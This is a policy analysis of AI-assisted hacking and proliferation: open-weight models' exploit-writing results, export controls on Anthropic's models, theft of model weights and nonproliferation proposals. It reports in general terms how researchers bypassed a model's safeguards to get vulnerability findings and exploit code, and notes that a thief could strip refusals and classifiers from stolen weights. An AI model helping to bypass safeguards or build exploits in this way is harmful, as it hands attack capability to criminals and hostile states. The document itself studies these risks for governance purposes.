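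Other tests of GLM-5.3 had less dramatic results. The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But in October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, which would mean that comparable models date from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up at writing exploits but was further behind in the other skills an attack requires.

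The dispute mattered less after December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's model with Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic had released in June. The two did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither finished the hardest one. Moonshot published its model's weights five months after Anthropic's release, so the gap has stayed about the same while both sides' models have become more capable.

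### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot tried to make its release less useful to hackers by withholding training data, an approach that biologists have tested with data on viruses. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got better at exploiting vulnerabilities as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The skill came from security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open-weight version, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

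On the company's own test, a version trained without the removal wrote a working exploit for 90.5% of recent vulnerabilities within three attempts. The released version did so for 81.0%. It failed twice as often but was still very capable. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user could make up the difference with four or five attempts instead of three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so some would remain unsolved even with more attempts.

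Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Moonshot has not released the untrimmed version, but the result is plausible. Knowledge of a particular virus is contained in a small set of sequences, whereas a very good programmer already has much of what hacking requires.

Moonshot justifies the release by arguing that open weights should not advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison supports the claim about timing.

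### The South Korean banks

Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees treat this as an early warning. Citing public reports, they say the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. Security staff use such tools to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them.

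The breaches are better established than the account of how they happened, which the committees take from other people's reporting. Even if that account is right, it does not show whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or paid DeepSeek for access. The difference matters for policy because DeepSeek could have cut off a paying customer. The choice of tool also does not identify the attacker, since an individual, a gang or a state could have obtained it.

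The model's contribution is even harder to judge. Some other open models are better at hacking than DeepSeek's. If the attacker used V4-Pro or something like it, AISI's results suggest that the model could not have carried out a long attack on a corporate network alone, even with nobody defending it. In that case, either a skilled person did much of the work, or the banks had weaknesses that took little skill to exploit.

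The model may have made the attacks faster and more numerous. AISI estimates that a long attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models in the comparison. At about a dollar per attempt, an attacker can try many targets. Several breaches within days would fit that explanation, but they would also fit a single flaw in software the banks shared.

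To measure the model's contribution, investigators would have to separate the model's steps from those of the tool and the human operator, then estimate how well the attacker would have done with the same tool but without the model. Knowing only that the attacker used AI is not enough to do either.

### The case for releasing weights

AISI, which documents the risks of open-weight models, also lists their benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to their work, and no supplier can change or withdraw it later. Some safety research requires the weights, because researchers cannot examine a model's internal workings through a chat window.

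Defenders benefit too, sometimes because closed models refuse to help them. Axios reports that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, the hosting site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had made them refuse the work. Zhipu offers to scan open-source software for bugs, and argues, in a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and volunteer programmers need advanced tools as much as large companies do. This is a strong argument for giving those people access, but Zhipu could scan their software without publishing the weights, so it is a weaker argument for publishing them.

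Open weights also make users less dependent on a few suppliers, which matters to anyone worried about the concentration of power in AI companies. The House committees, however, expect users to become dependent on China, citing heavy state support for Chinese developers and new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. China could withhold the next version of a model, but a company that already has a copy under a permissive licence can keep using it.

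### Marginal risk

People who defend open release often ask about a model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what a malicious person could already do. This is a good question, because a model that explains something found in every textbook adds little, however alarming the explanation sounds. The answer depends on the baseline used for comparison.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) gives a reason to be sceptical about how much AI adds to hacking, which is that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find without using such models. This is a fair description of a state with a large staff of hackers, for whom an open-weight model mainly saves time. A gang with one competent programmer has much less skill to start with, so the same model could add more to what it can do.

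When a software maker fixes a security flaw, the fix often becomes public before users receive it, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3, working alone, produced exploits this way for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest success took 12 hours. Previously, such attacks had required considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model.

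Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but only after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on setup and testing. The first attack would therefore be too expensive for most individuals but affordable for a small group, and later ones would be cheap for anyone who obtained the setup. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost roughly another $100,000 and failed. The researchers reported the extra flaw that their recent attacks relied on, and Firefox's makers fixed it. The researchers make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

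GLM-5.3 made a difference in this case, at least for attackers with some money and little expertise. The effect was largest for the small groups and gangs that could never have trained such a model.

The test is less useful when each new model is compared only with the previous one. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on GLM-5.3. Each step can look too small to object to, but together they took open models from well behind Mythos Preview to the level of its successor within half a year. A developer can avoid this problem by also comparing the new model with a fixed baseline, such as what the same attacker could do without AI.

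Moonshot's comparison with closed models has another weakness. A criminal can't make use of a closed model's abilities if the company refuses the requests and closes suspicious accounts. In that case, releasing the weights of an equally capable model helps criminals more than comparing test scores suggests. How much more depends on how well the refusals work.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that if open-weight models are about to reach the same level as closed ones, restricting the closed ones achieves little, and organisations should get on with strengthening their defences. The restriction did give defenders some time, though. AISI regards the gap as a period in which they can use the best closed models to fix vulnerabilities that attackers will soon be able to find. Four to seven months is enough to repair a browser many times, but may be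 too short for a hospital whose equipment hasn't been updated in years.

### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". The published file is not one of them, because a government could order a hosting site to remove it but could not recall the copies. The House committees also note that people adapt models, rename them and build them into other products. Zhipu is on the Entity List, but that does not stop people from downloading the models it releases.

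A downloader still needs chips, which officials can control at least in principle, but the amounts are very small. Sixty-four H100s have about a million units of processing performance, a twelfth of the limit in the November rule. Checks would work better at companies that host models, but an actor with a private copy can avoid those companies.

Controls affect future models more than those already released. A developer that cannot get enough chips, expert data or answers from a rival's model will take longer to produce a model worth downloading, and everyone who relies on its releases will also have to wait. In this way, American measures against Chinese companies indirectly affect terrorists and gangs, who are otherwise outside their scope. The delay lasts only until another capable developer publishes its weights.

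American policy partly works against keeping capable open-weight models from criminals. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, and their first recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, released in December, is a step toward one. A competitive American open-weight model might reduce American companies' dependence on China, but criminals could download it as easily as companies could.

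The Chinese government could do more than the US government to keep Chinese weights from spreading, because it has authority over the developers before they publish. It has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. For now, its official policy is to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and companies like Moonshot and Zhipu have commercial reasons to keep releasing their models.

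## Keeping a finished model closed: the June 2026 export control and the risk of theft

If a developer keeps a model's weights to itself, a rogue actor can use the model only through an account or by stealing the weights. In June 2026 the American government cut off account access to two of Anthropic's models for every customer in the world within a few hours. No control on data or chips has worked nearly as quickly or as widely. But the order lasted only 18 days, and it did nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

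### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the requirement covered the company's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that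 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | American organisations on a government list, and their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

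Security teams were among those who lost access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mentions allied countries whose cyber capabilities suffered. The 26 June exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to fix the problem that had worried the government.

### Why the government acted

The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, prompted the letter. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write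 code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relates the government's version, as told by former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes much the same complaint.

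Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It said every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If so, this particular bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with Amazon's report could check it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter two days after the order, though many of them had probably not seen the report.

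The government's best argument is that Fable 5 might have had bypasses nobody had found yet. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards. A small fault in those safeguards could reasonably make officials doubt the rest. But this argument applies to every capable model with imperfect safeguards, and the government placed export controls only on Anthropic's.

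Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### The terms for lifting it

Lutnick withdrew the control on 30 June. Spencer Fane lists three commitments by Anthropic in the withdrawal letter: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and computing power for government tests.

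Anthropic had meanwhile trained a better classifier, a small separate model that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often.

The Commerce Department kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter gives no criteria for this and no right to a hearing. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for releasing models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

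Nationality is a poor way to identify rogue actors. Under the letter, a violent American extremist could have kept an account, while a Canadian hospital could not. Checks on foreigners would also have been limited by Anthropic's ability to spot false identities, and the distillation campaigns had used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Even a permanent ban might have had only a short effect. Within 145 days of the order, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. But the ban could have delayed that model if American officials are right that Moonshot trained the model's predecessor on Fable 5's answers.

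### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule. The letter cited two powers, one covering goods that might reach foreign military intelligence and the other allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

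The legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model; they send questions to its servers and get answers back. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a release has to reveal the technology. That fits the position BIS had taken on remote computing since 2009. The House also passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked the power to regulate such access.

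The government will probably reply that distillation makes access to a model almost as good as a copy. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, though this is slow and difficult. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States still doesn't cover the version a computer runs. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that version controlled technology, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers controlled technology.

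Another theory is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information someone needs to make a restricted item. This would fit working attack code better than a recipe or a translated letter, so it supports blocking certain answers more than banning every foreigner from the model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the control a week later, which left the question open.

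### The precedent of encryption

Controls on software, data and other intangible goods have historically fared "far worse" than controls on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). The best-known precedent is encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

In the early 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long:

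2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion possible keys

In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one such key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on a network of university workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys available inside the United States were far too long to find this way.

Strong encryption spread abroad despite American export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years without bringing charges. The controls did not apply to printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code on paper. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made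 in 35 countries outside the United States. The American government dropped most of the controls the following year.

For years, the controls left people abroad with weak encryption if they used the standard export versions of American web browsers. So the controls restrained law-abiding companies and their ordinary customers, but did little to stop anyone who looked for stronger encryption.

This precedent fits open-weight models well but closed ones less well. The mathematics of encryption was in public journals, and a competent programmer could use it to write a strong encryption program. Nobody can rebuild Mythos 5 from a published description, and Anthropic wants to keep the weights secret whatever the law requires. The problem of substitutes does carry over. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the June order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities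 were available elsewhere, as encryption was. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop the spread of leading AI at all.

Physical goods can also be hard to control. Smugglers probably took several hundred thousand chips into China, which weakened American controls more than any known leak of a closed model.

### A licence category that nobody had to use

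The United States once had an export control specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a category, 4E091, for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Export law suits weights much better than it suits access to a model. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself".

Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in force and that the department had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. Several lawyers writing about the June order nonetheless assumed that the government had repealed the rule. The chip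 rule of 19 November 2026 removed the category, as Morrison Foerster notes, after 22 months in which no company had to comply with it.

The category would have been of little use in June, because Anthropic's customers don't receive weights. It also wouldn't have prevented theft, because a thief wouldn't apply for a licence. It would mainly have given officials a say over which foreign data centres could hold a leading model. They could still try to intervene in a particular case with another letter like Lutnick's.

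### RAND's five levels of security

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is still the main reference on theft. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Staff, time and budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
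| 3 | Criminal syndicate, well-funded terrorist group or insider | About ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. For the lower levels, it recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights in fewer places, letting fewer people access them, and having outsiders test the defences.

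Model weights are harder to account for than plutonium. When plutonium is stolen, inspectors are left with less material than the records show, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The developer has to detect the copying as it happens or find traces of it later, and may never learn of the theft.

The defence also has to work every time. Suppose that each serious attempt on a well-defended developer has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one of thirty independent attempts succeeds is then

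1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

The 2% is only an illustration, and real attempts would not be independent, because a developer learns from the ones it detects. But several companies hold leading models, and a rogue actor needs only one model to leak.

### How LLaMA got out

The best-known loss of control over a language model's weights was the leak of Meta's LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up 130 gigabytes, which a fast household connection can download in under 20 minutes.

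Meta asked websites to take the files down, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had. Within about another week the programmer Georgi Gerganov released free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. That July, Meta published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

Meta had given copies to many outsiders, so the leak is poor evidence of how well a closed developer could resist an attack. It does show the danger of trusting many people with the file. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer leaked an older model.

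This matters for closed models too, because developers usually run them at least partly in other companies' data centres. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so those companies' data centres presumably hold copies of the weights. These sites are well defended, but each one adds to the number that must be protected from theft.

### What developers say about their own security

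In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put in place more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard roughly matches RAND's level 3. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, it was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically target the company.

One of those controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It works because the files are so large. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take a few hours over a household gigabit connection, but two weeks at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the company much longer to notice the theft.

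Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends RAND's level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Level 2 is not designed to stop a criminal organisation. Google's actual defences may be much better than this minimum, and both companies have had more than a year to improve since they published these standards. The documents set out what the companies were aiming for, but outsiders cannot tell from them how well the defences work.

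Insiders are a problem for all of them. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software over about a year. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files did not include a model's weights, but they came from a company with some of the best security staff in the world.

### Who could steal a model and run it

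An outside individual or small group has little chance of stealing a model's weights from a developer with level 3 security. An employee with access to the weights is much more dangerous and needs neither money nor a team. The employee might act out of conviction, for pay, or under pressure from a foreign government.

Level 3 is meant to stop criminal organisations, so they would do better to target a developer with weaker defences. They could sell the stolen weights or demand a ransom for not publishing them. A terrorist group would probably find it easier to buy the weights from such a gang than to recruit its own hackers.

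A sanctioned state is the most plausible thief. North Korea and Russia both have experienced state hackers who can spend a year on one target, and the standards published in 2025 include no commitment to keep them out. A state would have good reason to keep the stolen model to itself, and if it did, the theft would not help gangs or terrorists.

The thief then has to run the model. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, but one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 64 chips, as a downloaded copy of Kimi does. A state could buy them and a gang could rent them, but an individual could afford to rent them for only a couple of days. Unlike someone who downloads a model, the thief would also have to steal the model's architecture and the software that runs it, or have engineers who could work them out.

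Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5, because the safeguards would be little obstacle. The classifiers that block dangerous requests run separately from the model, so a thief could leave them out. Further training could remove the model's tendency to refuse.

Most criminals would gain too little from stealing a model to justify the effort. A stolen model doesn't improve unless the thief trains it, and a gang that waits a few months can usually download a similar one for free. The weights most worth stealing are therefore those of unreleased models, which may be further ahead. Theft would also become more attractive if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, because thieves would then have no free substitute to wait for.

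## Proposals to keep advanced AI in few hands, and the objections

Export controls, security for model weights and vetted access all limit how many people can use the most capable AI. Some writers want governments to turn such measures into a lasting policy of keeping this AI in few hands. Critics reply that the policy can't work, or that if it did, it would give the remaining holders too much power. Governments had a similar argument about the atomic bomb in 1946.

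### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control the raw materials for atomic energy and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up, but only after the controls were in place.

The Soviet Union refused. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, lists scholars' explanations: the start of the Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. The Soviets would have had to accept controls while the Americans still had their bombs, and if the plan had collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to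 build more. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did better two decades later. According to Boudreaux, it became possible once each superpower could destroy the other, because both then wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further. If he is right, China would probably see an American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead the way the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan. An agreement to keep advanced AI from terrorist groups has a better chance, since neither country would have to accept second place.

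### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder why it was banned, and some would have worked it out. Governments could then have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live under constant surveillance without glass or electricity.

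Bostrom assumes only that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves, and calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If enough people can make a bomb, some of them will belong to this group.

How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm it does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make one weapon. If it is a small, bulky atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions of people after a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years. AI-assisted hacking seems closer to the bomb, because each attack does limited damage, while an engineered pandemic is closer to the germ. That is one reason people who want to restrict AI worry so much about virology knowledge in AI models.

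Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. He thinks a general defence against one would require worldwide real-time surveillance and much stronger global government. The economist Robin Hanson objects in a reply on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for new dangers. Bostrom also describes more limited measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines.

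### Ten holders or ten thousand

A short calculation shows why the number of holders might matter so much. If each holder has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and there are n holders, then

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, the yearly chance is about 0.1% with ten holders and about 63% with ten thousand. The 0.01% is made up, and the formula assumes that the holders act independently, are equally capable and can't be stopped. Changing the 0.01% or any of these assumptions makes a large difference to the result.

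| Assumption | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10 holders, 0.01% each | 0.1% |
| 10,000 holders, 0.01% each | 63% |
| 10,000 holders, of whom only 100 have the skill | 1% |
| 10,000 holders, defences stop 90% of attempts | 9.5% |
| 10,000 holders, defences stop 99% of attempts | 1% |
| 10,000 holders, all the danger falls in one year in a hundred | 1% |
| 10 holders, 1% each | 9.6% |

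The row that puts all the danger in one year in a hundred drops the assumption that the holders' risks are independent. Suppose that nobody can do serious harm in an ordinary year, but that once a century, on average, a shared weakness gives every holder a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each holder's long-run average risk is still 0.01% a year, but a bad year would produce roughly a hundred catastrophes. Something like this could happen if thousands of organisations depended on software with the same undiscovered flaw.

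As long as p is small, the answer depends almost entirely on n × p. Making each holder a hundred times less dangerous therefore helps as much as reducing the number of holders a hundredfold. This supports vetting a model's users, and defences that work against everyone, as much as limiting the number of holders.

Experience puts only a loose limit on p. If a million people had held a capable model for a year without causing a catastrophe, p would probably be below 0.0003%, because a higher value would mean a more than 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in that year. A safe year with one model is also only weak evidence that a more capable successor would be safe.

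### Several holders, but not one

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want advanced AI to stay with a few responsible states and their companies, rather than a single holder. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because they expect China to sabotage it before it succeeds. They think the leading powers will restrain each other by threatening such sabotage, much as nuclear powers deter each other from attacking.

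That threat works less well against terrorists, who are less predictable and may be hard to identify after an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments have to limit what terrorists can do, since they can't rely on changing what terrorists want.

They think governments should restrict a dangerous technology only if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe, and that everyone should have technology that mainly helps defenders. They would restrict AI-assisted biology because a new disease can spread while researchers are still looking for a treatment. They would also restrict AI that helps people attack power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave software flaws unfixed for years because they can't switch the system off or because the software's maker has gone out of business. They accept that a browser like Chrome is much easier to defend because its flaws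 are fixed frequently.

Their example of a terrorist group is Aum Shinrikyo, which they describe as having limited expertise. The group's failed biological attacks fit the argument better than its sarin attacks, because expert advice from an AI model might have supplied some of the skill the cult lacked.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three groups of controls. One of these, compute security, means knowing where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the buyer, owners would report each resale or move, and inspectors would visit data centres and check camera feeds. Broken chips would go through supervised disposal.

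Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. A round trip to Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's secret key and answering from another machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that chips stop working unless they are regularly reauthorised, and that they connect only to other approved chips. They don't expect these features to be perfect. The location check would help against smuggling, but it wouldn't identify a customer who rents the chip from abroad.

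The case for focusing on chips rests partly on a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that the leading developers need a lot of chips, but weaker evidence that a gang or a sanctioned state does, because the compute needed for any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, which is plausible for a centre with tens of thousands of chips but not for one with a few hundred.

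Information security means protecting weights and research ideas from theft. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to give fewer employees access, and governments to help companies vet staff and learn how foreign hackers work. They aim to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model out of conviction. They argue that keeping out the most capable states would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. This leaves a gap in the plan, because their definition of rogue actors includes small pariah states, and North Korea has far better hackers than any terrorist group.

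The last group, AI security, covers safeguards on models that people use through an account. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and give verified virologists access denied to anonymous customers. Governments would test the safeguards. Developers would be partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm, which would give them a reason to keep improving their safeguards without waiting for new rules.

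The controls are meant to overlap. If three independent barriers each let 10% of rogue actors through, only 0.1% would get past all three. But someone who downloads an open-weight model needs few chips, steals nothing and can remove the safeguards, so a single release bypasses all three barriers. The plan therefore depends heavily on its proposed international agreement not to release the weights of models with dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology. Unless China joins, the agreement would not cover the developers of the best open-weight models.

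China might have its own reasons to take part. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. They hope China will guard its AI chips for the same reason.

### Horowitz and Kahn: AI is too general and too easy to copy

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think any plan modelled on nuclear controls is a mistake. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons. Horowitz and Kahn would therefore govern AI mainly through existing bodies, such as those that set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

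Those bodies work well for companies that want to sell a lawful product, but a terrorist group won't ask an aviation authority to certify its software. Governing AI this way could prevent many accidents, but dealing with deliberate attacks would require something else.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI requires no input that a group of countries can keep from everyone else. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which only works if its members control something outsiders can't get without them. Chips come closest to being such an input for AI, but Horowitz and Kahn expect the few companies that dominate the supply to lose their lead eventually. Smuggling and more efficient training have strengthened this argument since 2025. Governments can still withhold what outsiders need to build the newest models for a while, but they can't prevent outsiders from building models like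 last year's.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, so what matters most is whether a country has one. They say AI is more like engines or electricity, where somewhat better technology is somewhat more useful. Keeping the best model from a country that has the second-best would then achieve little. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but consider it an unproven idea.

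This argument is convincing for armies and economies, but less so for a small terrorist group, which might need help with just one task it can't do. A model that gets a novice through nine of ten necessary steps may be useless to such a group, while a slightly better one could be disastrous. If there are thresholds like this, it makes sense to withhold models that cross them. But once a freely downloadable model has crossed one, restricting later models doesn't reduce that danger.

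### Resilience instead of denial

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to reject nonproliferation and invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

Critics mainly object that a policy of denying others advanced AI can fail suddenly. A single leak, or a discovery that makes training much cheaper, could give the capability to everyone at once, and a government that had relied on denial would not be ready. As training got cheaper, the government would also have to monitor more data centres to enforce the policy. Having few models is also dangerous if many products depend on the same one, because an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines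 ran Windows.

The pair returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal rulemaking process. The June order against Anthropic did all three.

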